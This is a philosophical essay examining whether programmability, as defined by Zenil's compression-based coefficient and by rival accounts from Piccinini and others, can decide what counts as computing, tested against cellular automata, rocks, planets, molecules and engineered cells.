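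Zenil's measure uses records of whole runs, which can differ between a machine that adds one and a machine that returns its input unchanged. Adding one to 111 means carrying three times to get 1000, whereas returning 111 requires no carrying. But Zenil mentions systems that transform their input through several steps and then restore it, and he says that these can behave differently from a system that merely lets its input through. A machine that scrambled a text and unscrambled it again could therefore have a higher ℂ than the machine that adds one, although it returned every text unchanged.

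The wire is also an awkward case for Piccinini. "Return the input" is a general rule, and a wire inside a computer has the function of delivering the digits it receives. He lists components that transmit digits separately from components that process them, but his definition, taken literally, seems to include both. He says he is describing the central properties of computing mechanisms, not giving necessary and sufficient conditions, so he can treat the wire as a borderline case.

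### Networks with fixed connections

Zenil uses neural networks as his example when he states the objection. A very small one has two inputs, x and y, and three units. Unit A fires if at least one input is 1, and unit B fires only if both are. The output unit fires if A fires and B does not, which happens when exactly one input is 1. Nobody can instruct the network to test whether both inputs are 1 instead, because that would require changing its connections.

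In his dissertation, Piccinini contrasts researchers who think the brain is like the hardware of a desktop computer, which can run different programs, with others who think it is a set of networks that each compute their own function. If computing required programs in the ordinary sense, the second group would not have a computational theory of the brain. According to the *Review of Physical Computation*, Piccinini's 2015 book lists artificial and natural neural networks among the things that an account of physical computation must count as computing.

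Zenil's wide sense includes the small network, but he says a logic circuit may fail to qualify if it can't react to external stimuli, or if the only interaction took place during its design and no observer could witness it. The network therefore qualifies only while somebody can change x and y.

### Every input a program

Piccinini's argument against the philosopher Robert Cummins shows a problem with the wide sense. Cummins held that to compute is to execute a program, and that to execute a program is to follow the steps it describes. But computer scientists do not describe ordinary, nonuniversal Turing machines as executing programs. If Cummins agrees with them, his view implies that those machines don't compute, although they are standard examples of things that do. If he says that they execute programs because some program describes their steps, he can no longer cite program execution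 to explain why a universal machine can do so much more.

A programmability criterion faces a similar choice. If only instructions count as programs, the adder and the small network don't compute. If every input counts, both compute, but the criterion doesn't yet explain why a laptop can do more than an adder, since both are programmable. Zenil answers that programmability comes in degrees, which is the right kind of answer. But his coefficient doesn't measure those degrees, because it ranks Rule 22 far above Rule 110, even though Rule 110 is universal.

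The laptop is more versatile than the adder because some of its inputs determine what it does with the others. A chess program determines how the laptop responds to the next mouse click, whereas neither of the numbers entered into an adder can make it multiply. A defender of the criterion could say that a system computes if its behaviour depends on inputs of any kind, and is a computer in the fuller sense if some inputs select the rule for processing the rest. This would count the adder as computing and explain the laptop's greater range. It would also concede most of Piccinini's point, because programmability in the ordinary sense would then distinguish more versatile devices from less versatile ones, while computing itself would require only a response to input.

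### Batch jobs and machines without input

A batch job is a program that runs from start to finish without outside contact, such as a payroll calculation left running overnight. Nothing anyone types while it runs affects it, so the test would find no response. Zenil accepts this as a legitimate objection. In 2012 he replies that somebody had to program the job at some time, so its computing is hidden from observers only temporarily. In 2013 he adds that the objection applies only between the job's start and finish, because the job has to interact with the outside when it starts or when it delivers a result. An observer could also detect the heat it gives off, or stop it by interfering with its energy supply.

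Only the starting of the job supports Zenil's case. Whoever started the payroll could have started a different job, so the computer is programmable. Reading the result doesn't show this, because people can also read the result of a machine that can give only one. Nor does giving off heat or stopping when the power is cut, since a kettle does both. Zenil admits that his account may treat something as not computing because it has no connection to the observer's world.

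He would do better to treat programmability as a disposition, as Blanco's group does. A computer that takes no keyboard input while it runs a batch job overnight is still a machine that people can program. On this view, the computer is the system that computes, and the batch job is one of the things it does.

The reply doesn't cover a machine that has only ever done one task. Suppose engineers build the four-digit adder with 7 and 5 permanently wired in. It goes through the same carries as an ordinary adder that receives 7 and 5 from outside. Zenil regards program and data as interchangeable, so he has no obvious reason to treat the two runs differently, yet his criterion counts only the ordinary adder as computing. He might reply that someone could still rewire the hard-wired adder, since he allows any means of changing a system's behaviour. But he rejects a similar argument about rocks.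 He says that someone could use a rock's particles to build a programmable device, but that this does not make the rock programmable when we describe it as a rock.

Behaviour also can't distinguish this adder from a device that simply displays a stored 12, since both show 12 every time. Piccinini's approach can at least distinguish them, because only the adder contains components that add.

Piccinini's definition of computation doesn't clearly include machines that run without input, since it refers to generating outputs from inputs. He notes that in Turing's 1936 paper every computation begins with the same input, an empty string. Turing's first example, a machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, has no data to respond to. Piccinini says that computations without inputs can be defined, but sets them aside as of little interest for his purposes. Zenil can't do that so easily, because his criterion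 excludes them. If a system computes only when its behaviour varies with its input, then Turing's machine, used as Turing described it, does not compute.

### The same cases with ordinary programs

The two accounts that stay closer to the ordinary sense of "program" treat these devices in different ways. Blanco's group asks which codes a device accepts, and Wiggershaus asks how far people can reconfigure it:

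| Device | Codes it accepts, for Blanco's group | How far people can reconfigure it, for Wiggershaus |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit adder | 256 pairs of numbers | Not at all |
| Pocket calculator | Sequences of key presses | Slightly, if choosing × instead of + changes its function |
| Machine that adds one | Every number it can read | Not at all |
| Machine that returns its input | Every string it can read | Not at all |
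| Network with fixed connections | Every pattern of inputs | Not at all while the connections stay fixed |
| Computer running a batch job | Every job that someone could have loaded | As far as any other computer |

Blanco's group can say that all six devices compute to some degree, provided that numbers and input patterns count as codes. Like Zenil's, their account then has the drawback of treating data as programs. Their ordering also gives an odd result if an observer records only what each machine prints. The machine that returns its input then ranks as high as a universal Turing machine, because it can print any string if given that string first. The group's stronger relation avoids this result by requiring one machine to run a program that interprets the other's programs, which a machine that only returns its input can't do.

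Wiggershaus's account doesn't rule out fixed devices, because he doesn't make programmability a condition of computing. Anyone who made his definition of programmability a condition would have to deny that the adder computes. A calculator with a + key and a × key might then compute, while an adding machine with only a + key would not, even if both used identical circuits to work out 7 + 5.

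## Is reacting to inputs enough to be programmable?

A cat reacts to almost everything people do to it, but hardly anyone would call it programmable. Zenil's wide sense of the word includes devices like the adder because their behaviour depends on their input, but that dependence alone does not give anyone control over what happens. His verbal definition leaves control vague, so his account relies heavily on the coefficient ℂ. But ℂ is near zero for some systems that respond to every change of input, and it is highest for a rule that ignores part of its input.

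### Rule 30 never loses its input

According to Zenil, Rule 30 fails to react to changes in its input, just like Rule 0, which turns every cell white. This is true of Rule 0. It is false of Rule 30, as one can prove from the rule itself:

new cell = left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour)

Here OR gives 1 if at least one of its two terms is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Suppose two starting rows differ in a single cell. One place to the right of it, the new cell has the changed cell as its left neighbour, and its other two ingredients are the same in both rows. XOR always passes on a change in one term, so the new cells differ. No cell further to the right can differ yet. At the next step the argument applies again to the new rightmost difference, which therefore moves one place to the right at every step, forever. Inputs 0 and 1 from Zenil's own list show this:

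```
          input 0       input 1       cells that differ
step 0    □□□□□■□□□□    □□□□■■□□□□    ....x.....
step 1    □□□□■■■□□□    □□□■■□■□□□    ...x.x....
step 2    □□□■■□□■□□    □□■■□□■■□□    ..x.x.x...
step 3    □□■■□■■■■□    □■■□■■■□■□    .x.xx..x..
step 4    □■■□□■□□□■    ■■□□■□□□■■    x.x.xx..x.
```

Someone who knows the rule can even run it backwards. The left neighbour equals the new cell XOR (cell OR right neighbour), so they can start in the white area at the far right and work out the previous row cell by cell, then the row before that, back to the input. The same calculation lets them choose the pattern in a stretch of the row after any number of steps, but this control is rather useless because they have to do all the work beforehand.

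Rule 30 also does more than preserve its input. *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) studies starting rows in which some cells are variables. One such row is *a*, *b*, black, black on a white background, where *a* and *b* may each be black or white. Within six steps, each of the 16 possible functions of *a* and *b* appears as the colour of some cell. For example, at step 6 the cell in the position of the first fixed black cell is black exactly when *a* and *b* both started black. With three variables between two black cells, all 256 possible functions appear within 44 steps. An observer has to know which cell to read and at which step, but that cell's colour depends on the input as precisely as the output of any logic circuit does.

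ℂ misses all this because Rule 30's records are about equally irregular, each in its own way.

An encryption chip, which people actually build, raises the same difficulty. Suppose the chip has a fixed key and receives either a blank page or a page of a novel. The two outputs have the same length, both look like noise, and gzip can shrink neither. A recipient with the key can still recover the original page from each. Zenil's verbal definition makes the chip as programmable as a pocket calculator, since its output depends completely on its input, but his coefficient places it next to Rule 0.

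### The highest score goes to Rule 22

Under Rule 22 a cell turns black if exactly one cell among itself and its two neighbours is black. Inputs 9 and 10 on Zenil's list are neighbours, and after a single step they lead to the same row:

```
input 9     ■■□■■    becomes    ■□□□□□■
input 10    ■■■■■    becomes    ■□□□□□■
```

From then on the two histories are identical, so nobody could tell from any later row which input Rule 22 received. Rule 22, at the top of the table, destroys information that the rule at the bottom would have kept. This does not disqualify it as a computer, because an adder also loses information when it gives 12 for both 7 + 5 and 8 + 4. But it does show that ℂ does not rank systems by how well they carry information from input to output.

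Rule 22 gets its score from the difference in compressed length between its nested and its disordered patterns. Someone with Zenil's list of its most sensitive inputs could use the rule as a switch with two settings, which fits his doubt that it is versatile enough to be universal. ℂ grows with the difference in compressed length between the settings, and the number of settings matters only if it changes the average difference. A machine with a thousand different behaviours would score zero if they were all equally compressible.

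Control requires a goal. To control a system, a person has to decide what it should do, find an input that makes it do that, and get the same result again. No comparison of records can supply the goal, so the compression program has no information about what anyone wanted the system to do.

### How little a positive value demands

An old valve radio tuned between stations is a computer by Zenil's 2012 definition, which requires ℂ to be positive only for some t and n. The radio's two inputs are "off" and "on". If someone switches it on, it warms up silently for ten seconds and then hisses. Suppose a recording of silence compresses to almost nothing and each second of hiss adds 100 bytes:

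| Seconds t | Difference in compressed length | Difference divided by t |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 30 | 2,000 | 67 |

The values in the last column rise, so the fitted line has a positive slope and the radio computes. Over longer runs the values level off towards 100 and the slope falls towards zero, but the definition requires only one success.

The published figures contain similar successes. Zenil's definition doesn't specify where the series of runs begins or how many runs it must include. For Rule 1, which gives a simple pattern whatever its input, the average difference c falls from 0.087 to 0.017 over nine entries and then rises to 0.021, so a line through the last two entries slopes upwards. For Rule 30, a line through the last four of the ten printed entries has a slope of about 0.06, more than twice the value Zenil gives for Rule 45. Raising the threshold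 doesn't solve the problem either, because any threshold low enough to admit Rule 110, at 0.27, also admits Rule 22.

### Zenil's replies to technical objections

When Zenil answers the objection that different processes can compress to the same length, he relies on the invariance theorem. This is the result that switching between universal machines U and V changes a string's complexity by at most a constant k:

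|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ k for every string s.

The theorem guarantees that a large enough difference in complexity doesn't depend on the choice of machine. If k is 1,000 bits and one record is 3,000 bits more complex than another when measured on U, it is at least 1,000 bits more complex on V. But the theorem compares two machines on one string. It doesn't imply that two different strings have different complexities, and the reply depends on this. Nor does it cover gzip, which is not a universal machine and whose error in estimating complexity can grow without limit. Encrypted pages show how large that error can be. A short program can print an encrypted blank page, since it needs only the key, the cipher and the page's length, whereas a program that prints an encrypted novel must in effect contain the novel. The complexities therefore differ greatly, but a compressor that could detect the difference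 would be close to breaking the cipher.

Zenil acknowledges that the constant can be large but says that increasing t eventually overcomes it. This is wrong for elementary automata, because longer runs do not increase the difference between the true complexities of two records from the same rule.

He also argues that Rule 30 starting from one black cell is a different system from Rule 30 starting from 01 repeated ten times, since one can always build the input into the machine. That explains why the records may differ in complexity. But it also undermines the criterion, which is about one system behaving in different ways, because no system is ever reprogrammed if every input makes a new one.

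The choice of inputs is also a problem, not just their order. Zenil's list contains only finite patterns on a white background, so however long it grows, it never includes a row with a repeating pattern on both sides. Cook's programs for Rule 110 are all rows of that kind, so the value of 0.27 for Rule 110 comes from inputs that include none of the programs that make it universal. The background can matter a great deal. Zenil cites Rule 40, which behaves simply from finite patterns and chaotically from certain random ones. He concedes that for natural systems it is often unclear what the list should contain, because quantities such as temperature vary continuously and must be divided into steps.

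Zenil calls systems with hidden abilities "encrypted systems" and imagines Rule 110 behaving like Rule 30. A machine could do this by keeping a Rule 110 row inside and displaying each cell XORed with a digit from a fixed random-looking sequence. Anyone who knows the sequence can undo the disguise with one operation per cell, so the machine is still universal and nearly as efficient as Rule 110, but its displayed records all look like noise. He accepts that the compression program can give a misleading result for such a system. So his conjecture has a counterexample even if it covers only efficient universal machines, unless a chance upward slope somewhere is enough to satisfy it.

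Any test of limited length can miss slow systems. Zenil's calculations stopped at 600 steps, so a machine that counts down from a million before it does anything with its input would appear inert. He expects few such cases because of a halting theorem by Cristian Calude and Michael Stay, but that theorem is about programs picked at random, and the systems of interest may be exceptions. In 2012 Zenil conjectured that all Busy Beaver machines with more than two states are universal. Busy Beaver machines are those that run longest or print most before they halt, among all machines of the same size. If he is right, some of the simplest universal machines are also among the slowest to finish.

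### Conrad's price of programmability

Michael Conrad argued in "The Price of Programmability" (1988) that a system gives something up by being programmable. According to notes on that chapter by Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, Conrad counted a real system as programmable if its user's manual is finite. In *Conformation-Based Computing*, Conrad and Zauner (2003) explain that a programmer has to be able to invoke a chosen set of formal rules, and the system has to follow them rigidly. They claim that a system can't combine this kind of programmability with efficiency and the capacity to evolve.

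They measure efficiency by the share of possible interactions that a system uses. If a system has n particles that could all serve as working parts, up to n² interactions between them might contribute to solving a problem. In a programmable system, each part must keep behaving as the manual describes when someone adds more parts. It can therefore take only a fixed number of inputs, C, and the number of usable interactions grows only as C × n. With a million particles and ten interactions for each, the system uses one possible interaction in 100,000. If only one part works at a time, it uses one in a trillion.

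According to the argument about evolution, a short program that produces complicated behaviour is a highly compressed description of that behaviour, so changing one bit usually changes the behaviour drastically. Evolution needs small changes that mostly have small effects. Proteins allow this because many partly redundant parts contribute to their folding. A programmable machine could simulate this tolerance of small changes, but the simulation would use much of its computing power.

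Conrad and Zauner also question the phrase "general-purpose computer". A device that turns n-bit inputs into m-bit outputs corresponds to a table of m × 2ⁿ bits. Each elementary rule is such a table, with three input bits and one output bit, so there are 2⁸ = 256 of them. With only four bits for a program, programmers could specify at most 16. For images of 10 by 10 black and white pixels, the table for a single yes-or-no classification would fill about 10²⁰ gigabytes, and most such tables have no appreciably shorter description. In practice, programmers can therefore specify only the small class of tables that have short programs.

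At the opposite extreme, Zauner and Conrad's *Parallel Computing with DNA* describes an "anti-universal machine", whose hardware is built for a single instance of a problem. A milder example is the proposal in Conrad and Zauner's *DNA as a vehicle for the self-assembly model of computing* (1998) to code each input signal as a short strand of DNA, with a chemical tag for 1 and no tag for 0. The strands attach to a long backbone, and the tags affect how much of the resulting double helix twists to the left instead of the right. Measuring the twist sorts the inputs into two groups. A designer can prescribe where the strands attach, because ordinary chemistry makes that predictable, but can't prescribe the twisting in the same way, because it depends on interactions along the whole molecule. To get the right groups, experimenters would have to vary the strands, the backbone or the surrounding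 solution and keep whatever works.

If the trade-off is real, it matters for any criterion based on programmability. Conrad and Zauner conclude that biological systems, as products of evolution, must be efficient and adaptable rather than programmable, yet they describe these systems as processing information rather well. Anyone who required programmability in Conrad's sense would have to deny that these systems compute. In Zenil's sense, the DNA device is programmable, since it reacts to its inputs and experimenters can shape its responses. Zenil quotes Conrad in support of his account, but on this point Conrad's work counts against it.

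The interaction count measures how many possibilities a programmable design gives up, but not how many of them would have been useful, so it is at best suggestive as a measure of lost efficiency. *Breaking of the Trade-Off Principle between Computational Universality and Efficiency* (Gunji and Uragami, 2020) looks for a related trade-off in the elementary automata. It measures a rule's universality by the share of all possible rows that the rule can reach, and its efficiency by the average time taken to reach them, and finds that the more universal rules are less efficient. Reaching many rows is much weaker than following a manual, however, since Rule 204 scores full marks for universality by leaving every row unchanged. Rule 204 also does badly on efficiency by construction, because each row is reachable only from itself and every other starting row incurs a fixed penalty. The paper's more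 interesting finding is that about half of the rules can beat the trade-off if cells skip updates at random.

### Making one automaton do another's work

A direct way to test control is to pick a behaviour in advance and see whether some input produces it. Riedel and Zenil (2015) do this in *Cross-boundary Behavioural Reprogrammability Reveals Evidence of Pervasive Universality* by trying to make one automaton emulate another. They replace every white cell of the starting row with one block of cells and every black cell with another block. Then they run the first automaton for a fixed number of steps and translate the blocks back into single cells. The emulation succeeds if, for every starting row, the result matches what the second automaton produces in one step.

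Rule 94, for example, emulates Rule 90 if one simply doubles every cell. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if its two neighbours differ:

```
Rule 90, one step      □□■□□   becomes   □■□■□

Rule 94, doubled row   □□ □□ ■■ □□ □□
after one step         □□ □■ ■■ ■□ □□
after two steps        □□ ■■ □□ ■■ □□
```

Undoing the doubling in the last line gives □■□■□. The two rules differ only for a black cell between two white ones, which never occurs in a doubled row. Other emulations are less obvious. With blocks of seven cells, Rule 54 emulates Rule 51, which reverses the colour of every cell.

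The most telling result is that Rule 45, which looks random and has a ℂ of only 0.026, can emulate Rule 15. Riedel and Zenil found blocks that make it do so, taking ten steps for each step of Rule 15. Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's colour, so each step moves the row one place to the right and reverses the colours. Rule 45 can therefore carry any message coded in these blocks intact. Yet three years earlier Zenil had cited the inability of random-looking systems to transmit information as evidence for his conjecture. Riedel and Zenil write of such rules that "this uncontrollability is only apparent", and that seeming hard to control is no reason to rule them out as universal.

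They go further and interpret their results as evidence that universality is pervasive. They searched all blocks of up to 15 cells for the elementary rules and up to 12 for a larger family of 65,536 rules. Almost every elementary rule emulated at least one other, and the number of emulations grew with block size. But about 99 per cent of the emulations they counted among elementary rules were of Rule 204, Rule 170 (which shifts the row one place left) or Rule 150 (which XORs three neighbouring cells). No elementary rule emulated one from Rule 110's class. They use a strong notion of universality, which requires a rule to emulate every other automaton by means of blocks, and no elementary rule is known to meet it.

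Riedel and Zenil also warn that their results could be misleading, since suitably coded rows make up a vanishing fraction of all rows. A rule may behave remarkably on those rows and trivially on almost all others. They also found no features common to the blocks that worked, so anyone who wants a particular behaviour has to try one block after another, which is a laborious form of control. ℂ takes less computation, but it can't establish, as an emulation does, that somebody chose a behaviour and got it.

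Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, found a case that does not need rare starting rows. Alternating three trivial rules along the row emulates Rule 110, and the system settles into this behaviour from random starting rows more than 90 per cent of the time. However, the instructions here are in the arrangement of the rules, which stays fixed throughout the run, whereas Riedel and Zenil change only the starting row.

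None of this has settled whether Rule 30 is universal. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* calls proving or disproving this probably the most striking unsolved problem of its kind. The usual proofs rely on localised structures that carry signals and collide, as in Rule 110, and Rule 30 shows hardly any. Zenil suspects that the encoding needed to program such a rule would have to be as sophisticated as a universal computer. Simpler questions also remain open. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a web page from October 2026, nobody can yet prove whether the column below the first black cell ever repeats. The main open problem in *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems*, from the same month, is whether a certain family of starting rows yields every possible function for any number of variables.

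## What the criterion says of rocks, lamps, cells, brains and the universe

Anyone can start a cellular automaton from any row and record every cell. Rocks, stomachs and brains are harder to test, but Zenil wants his criterion to cover them too. In 2013 he ranked some physical objects by ℂ and asked whether each exceeds the observer's threshold δ:

| Object | ℂ, according to Zenil | Above δ? |
|---|---|---|
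| General-purpose digital computer | Far above δ | Yes |
| Human brain | Far above δ | Yes |
| Calculator or other specific-purpose computer | At least zero, but below δ | Yes/No |
| Lamp | About zero | No |
| Rock | Zero | No |

The table records the values Zenil expects; nobody measured them. He writes that he will "refrain from exact evaluations" of ℂ, and the calculations he refers to concern cellular automata and other abstract machines. He also gives no number for δ.

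Zenil answered the complaint that the threshold δ is arbitrary by arguing that laptops and brains pass any threshold if they run for long enough. He added that one can always set δ so that lamps and rocks fail, so the choice of δ matters only for systems in the middle of the ranking.

The claim about laptops fails, because under Zenil's formula the ℂ of a device of fixed size can't keep growing. Suppose a camera takes a million-bit picture of a laptop's screen once a second. After t seconds the record is at most t million bits long, so the compressed lengths of two records differ by at most about t million bits. Dividing that difference by t gives at most about a million, however long the laptop runs. The average difference c can grow towards that limit for a while, but the line fitted to it must eventually flatten. After three weeks its slope must be below 1 in these units, so an observer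 who set δ at 1 would conclude that the laptop does not compute. Elementary automata avoid this limit only because their patterns keep spreading into new cells. Zenil could stop dividing by t, which would give the laptop a steady positive value, but a radio that hisses when switched on would then have one too.

### Lamps, fridges and rocks

A lamp has two inputs, on and off, and two behaviours. ℂ depends on how much the compressed records differ, and a working lamp scores low because films of steady light and of darkness both compress to almost nothing. Zenil instead infers that its ℂ is close to zero from its small number of inputs. A lamp that flickers more and more because a contact loosens as it warms up would score higher than a working one.

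A fridge has endless possible inputs, since people can put almost anything in it. Zenil treats the cooled object as the output and gives the fridge a small ℂ because it performs a single task. The four-digit adder, which he would like to count as computing, also performs a single task. He says that if lamps and fridges compute, it is hard to see what doesn't, so he relies on the threshold to exclude them.

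He gives the abacus a value near zero because its beads do not move unless a person moves them. This is a stricter standard than the one he applies to laptops, which also do nothing until somebody switches them on and gives them work.

The rock gets exactly zero because it looks the same whatever anyone does to it. Zenil takes this to answer the question in Chalmers's title, whether a rock implements every finite-state automaton. On his account it implements none, because nobody can program it. His picture of rock-like behaviour is Rule 4, under which a black cell survives only if both its neighbours are white:

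```
input              □■□□■■□■□
every later step   □■□□□□□■□
```

Yet in his 2012 paper he describes the same rule as a filter that can perform some very simple computations. He adds that one could not build a typical logic gate with it, but it can compute the NOR function in one step. If the left and right neighbours of a black cell carry two inputs, the cell stays black only if both inputs were white. Any logic circuit can be built from NOR gates, but Rule 4's gates can't be combined this way, because its pattern never changes after the first step and so one gate can't feed another.

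A real rock also responds to some things. It keeps the marks of a chisel, much as Rule 4 keeps its isolated cells, and a thermometer on its surface records different temperatures in sun and shade. The value of zero applies to a rock that somebody only looks at.

### Planets, storms and stomachs

Piccinini requires that planetary systems, hurricanes and digestion not count as computing. Zenil replies that a digestive system has the kind of parts and functions that Piccinini looks for in a computer, and he prefers to make no claim about such cases. But setting δ so that lamps and rocks fail the criterion also decides in advance which things must not compute. Piccinini can at least give a reason for his exclusion, which is that a stomach has to act on food, as a mousetrap has to act on a mouse, so its process is not medium-independent.

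Digestion would probably pass Zenil's test, since different meals produce different chemical responses and people can choose the meal. The test can't be applied to hurricanes, because nobody can run the same hurricane again from a different input. Meteorologists can rerun a simulated hurricane, but ℂ would then describe their program.

Zenil suggests that one can think of gravitation as carrying out some sort of computation, with its programmability limited to the task of pulling objects towards each other and keeping them on their paths. Campbell and Yang go further in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* (2021) and answer yes.

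Campbell and Yang defend the counterfactual account of computing. On this account, a system computes a function f if there is a fixed mapping between its physical states and f's inputs and outputs, and if, whatever input state someone put it into, it would reliably reach the state that matches f's value. For the solar system, the input is the position, velocity and mass of every body at one time, the output is their state at a later time, and the laws of motion determine f. No one can move Jupiter, so they imagine God's hand doing it. They note that a laptop would keep its dispositions even on a planet whose only intelligent inhabitants were ants too weak to press the keys.

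Jack Copeland tried to exclude the solar system by requiring that a computing system also have an architecture and an algorithm, and challenged his opponents to say what these were for the planets. Campbell and Yang respond with a cellular automaton. Three yes-or-no answers can locate the Earth roughly along one axis, each halving the remaining range, and three more can locate it along another. The six answers fill six cells, which might read 110000. The cells form a loop with a marker that shows where the row begins, and each cell's rules depend on the whole loop. If the Earth's next position is 011000, six rules produce the change. One rule sets the first cell to 0 when the row reads 110000.

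A row of six cells has 64 possible states, so a complete set needs 64 × 6 = 384 rules. Describing the sun and eight planets with six numbers each, at twenty bits a number, would take 1,080 cells and more than 10³⁰⁰ rules. This meets Copeland's challenge by turning the laws of motion into an enormous look-up table. One can do the same for any deterministic system, and the table doesn't explain how the planets get from one state to the next. The match is also only approximate, because two positions that share a row of cells now may need different rows a second later, and a rule that depends only on the cells can't get both right. Finer divisions reduce this error but do not remove it.

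Campbell and Yang conclude that the solar system computes, and they see no real problem with this conclusion. It doesn't imply that the planets think, because what they compute is nothing like what a brain computes.

Programmability seems to offer an easy way to resist this. The same automaton could have received rules for playing chess, but no arrangement of the planets would make them play chess. Campbell and Yang reply that the line between a machine's architecture and its algorithm is a convention. One can keep a switch permanently off by welding it, padlocking it and throwing away the key, attaching a "do not touch" notice, or agreeing with the other operators to leave it alone. Campbell and Yang hold that all four methods make the setting part of the architecture, so one can redescribe a programmable machine as a fixed one.

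The four methods differ if what matters is what people could get the machine to do. Anyone can ignore a notice, but getting past a padlock takes bolt cutters, and getting past a weld takes a torch. Zenil can't easily use this answer, though, because his wide sense of programming allows any means, including bolt cutters.

### Programming a thing and building another

Zenil deals with part of this problem by considering a system at one scale at a time. Nobody can get a table to do much, so its ℂ is very low. But its atoms could form part of a computer if they were arranged differently, and researchers who study programmable matter hope to build materials that people can reconfigure. An object with a low ℂ may therefore contain things with a higher one. In an ordinary computer, each component usually has a lower ℂ than the whole machine because it does far less.

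In 2012 Zenil allows that someone who considers reprogramming a table's matter may say that the table is computing itself, because its atoms could be computing something else. The physicist Seth Lloyd makes a similar claim about everything in the universe. But what the atoms could do in another arrangement doesn't show that they are computing anything in this one. Zenil's 2013 position is firmer, because he assesses a rock only as a rock.

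Choosing a scale doesn't settle which changes count as programming. A carpenter can saw a table into a shelf, and a factory can turn sand into chips. Zenil says that computers are the result of reprogramming a part of the universe. If building counts as programming, sand and nearly everything else are programmable.

One could require that an intervention leave intact whatever responded to it, so that the same kind of intervention can be made again. A music box can take another cylinder after its owner changes the first, but a carpenter who has made a table into a shelf no longer has a table to change. This rule fits the ordinary sense of programming better than "by any means" does, but applying it requires deciding which part of a system is the machine and which is the program.

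The choice is awkward in a study of molecules that Zenil helped to write. Terrazas, Zenil and Krasnogor (2013), in *Exploring Programmable Self-Assembly in Non-DNA based Molecular Computing*, simulated flat, square molecules called porphyrins settling on a gold surface. Chemical groups on a molecule's sides determine how strongly it sticks to its neighbours. The team dropped two kinds of molecule onto a grid of 256 by 256 places until they covered a quarter of it. At each step a molecule could hop or turn, at a rate proportional to

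exp(−E / 0.028),

where E is the energy, in electronvolts, needed to break it loose. Raising E by 0.1 makes a move about 36 times rarer.

They varied four energies: the attraction within each kind, the attraction between the two kinds, and the attraction to the surface. Ten values for each of the first three and six for the last give 6,000 combinations. At the end of each run they compressed a picture of the grid. The table gives some of the compressed lengths:

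| Attraction between the two kinds (eV) | Weak attraction to the surface (0.5) | Strong attraction to the surface (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 535 | 8,780 |
| 0.2 | 2,817 | 8,857 |
| 0.5 | 4,013 | 9,042 |
| 0.6 | 5,624 | 9,075 |
| 1.0 | 6,519 | 9,112 |

On the weakly attracting surface, changing one energy makes the compressed picture twelve times as long. On the strongly attracting surface, where the attractions within each kind are somewhat different, the same change adds 4 per cent. Terrazas and colleagues did not calculate ℂ, which requires records of whole runs. Their experiment comes closer to testing control than ℂ does, because they varied one parameter at a time and mapped the results. Still, they didn't pick a structure in advance and find molecules that would form it. They call this the backward problem and consider it the hardest in the field. They report that Erik Winfree and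 others had already solved a version of it in the laboratory with DNA. That group chose the sequences at the ends of small DNA tiles to make flat lattices with a stripe at every second or every fourth unit.

In a laboratory, a chemist who wants to change the attraction between porphyrins has to make different molecules. This counts as programming only if the gold surface is the machine and the molecules are the program, because a clean surface can take a different set of molecules.

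### Cells that calculate

With cells, it is easier to say what stays the same. In *Nature* in 2012, Simon Ausländer, Martin Fussenegger and colleagues at ETH Zurich described mammalian cells that do binary arithmetic, and Zenil cites their work as an example of reprogramming a cell. According to the university's account, *Molecular algebra in mammalian cells* (2012), the team gave the cells networks of artificial genes that respond to phloretin, a substance from apples, and to the antibiotic erythromycin. In one version, the cell works as an AND gate, making a fluorescent protein and glowing only if both are present.

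The team combined such gates into a half-adder, which adds two one-digit binary numbers. If only one substance is present, the cell computes 1 + 0 = 1. If both are, it computes 1 + 1 = 10, so the output for the sum is off and the output for the carry is on. Another combination of gates subtracts. Fussenegger said the cells were "nowhere near as efficient as a PC".

People can change what such a cell does by changing its input or its genes. Adding phloretin gives it another input, like keying a number into an adding machine. To turn an AND gate into a half-adder, the researchers have to supply other genes. A finished cell therefore resembles a fixed device with four possible inputs, and a cell that is ready to receive genes resembles a programmable machine that has not yet been programmed.

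Later designs blur this division. Weinberg (2017) reports 113 gene circuits in human kidney cells and T cells, of which 109 worked as intended without adjustment. They include a full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carry, and a look-up table with six inputs and one output. If two of the table's inputs carry data, the other four can set the output for each of the four combinations of data, which allows 2⁴ = 16 different functions. Chemical signals would then set the function, and the cell would be programmable in the ordinary sense without new genes.

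These circuits rely on recombinases. According to the review *Programming Next‐Generation Synthetic Biosensors by Genetic Circuit Design*, these enzymes can flip a stretch of DNA or cut it out. The cell can't return to its earlier setting after a cut, so that part of it can be programmed only once.

Kim, Bojar and Fussenegger (2019), in *A CRISPR/Cas9-based central processing unit to program complex logic computation*, built a half-adder inside single human cells. They use variants of Cas9, a protein that short strands of RNA can direct to particular genes, as the processor, and they call the RNA strands genetic software. The comparison with a computer holds up well, because the same protein can work with many different strands.

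The review *Engineering natural molecule-triggered genetic control systems for tunable gene- and cell-based therapies* notes that the antibiotics in some designs are toxic, including tetracycline, one of the three triggers in a full adder that Fussenegger's team built in 2018. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), a survey, lists engineered gene circuits that classify, store memories and count events in their surroundings, and says that most work on computing cells has aimed at digital logic. It also describes microbes that divide a task among themselves and communicate by chemical signals. Such a population computes through the interaction of many cells, so a test of any single cell would miss the computation.

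### Before anyone programmed the cell

The half-adder cell did not add before 2012, and whether it computed anything at that time depends on what one requires of a program. In Zenil's wide sense it did compute, because an ordinary cell already responds to changes in its surroundings. *High-Performance Biocomputing in Synthetic Biology* also concludes that biological systems compute, but it defines computation as processing input information by pre-defined rules to produce output.

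Blanco's group counts a cell as an interpreter because it takes genes as codes and produces the behaviour they prescribe. It does this with genes that nobody designed, and a virus uses the same ability to make a cell produce more viruses. On this view, the ETH team supplied a new program to a system that already ran programs. Wiggershaus, by contrast, limits automata to artefacts, so for him the untouched cell was not programmable. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, count single cells among the computers that nobody constructed.

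The untouched cell could have become a half-adder, but none of these answers implies that it was already computing sums. A laptop without a chess program could likewise be programmed to play chess, but it is not already doing so.

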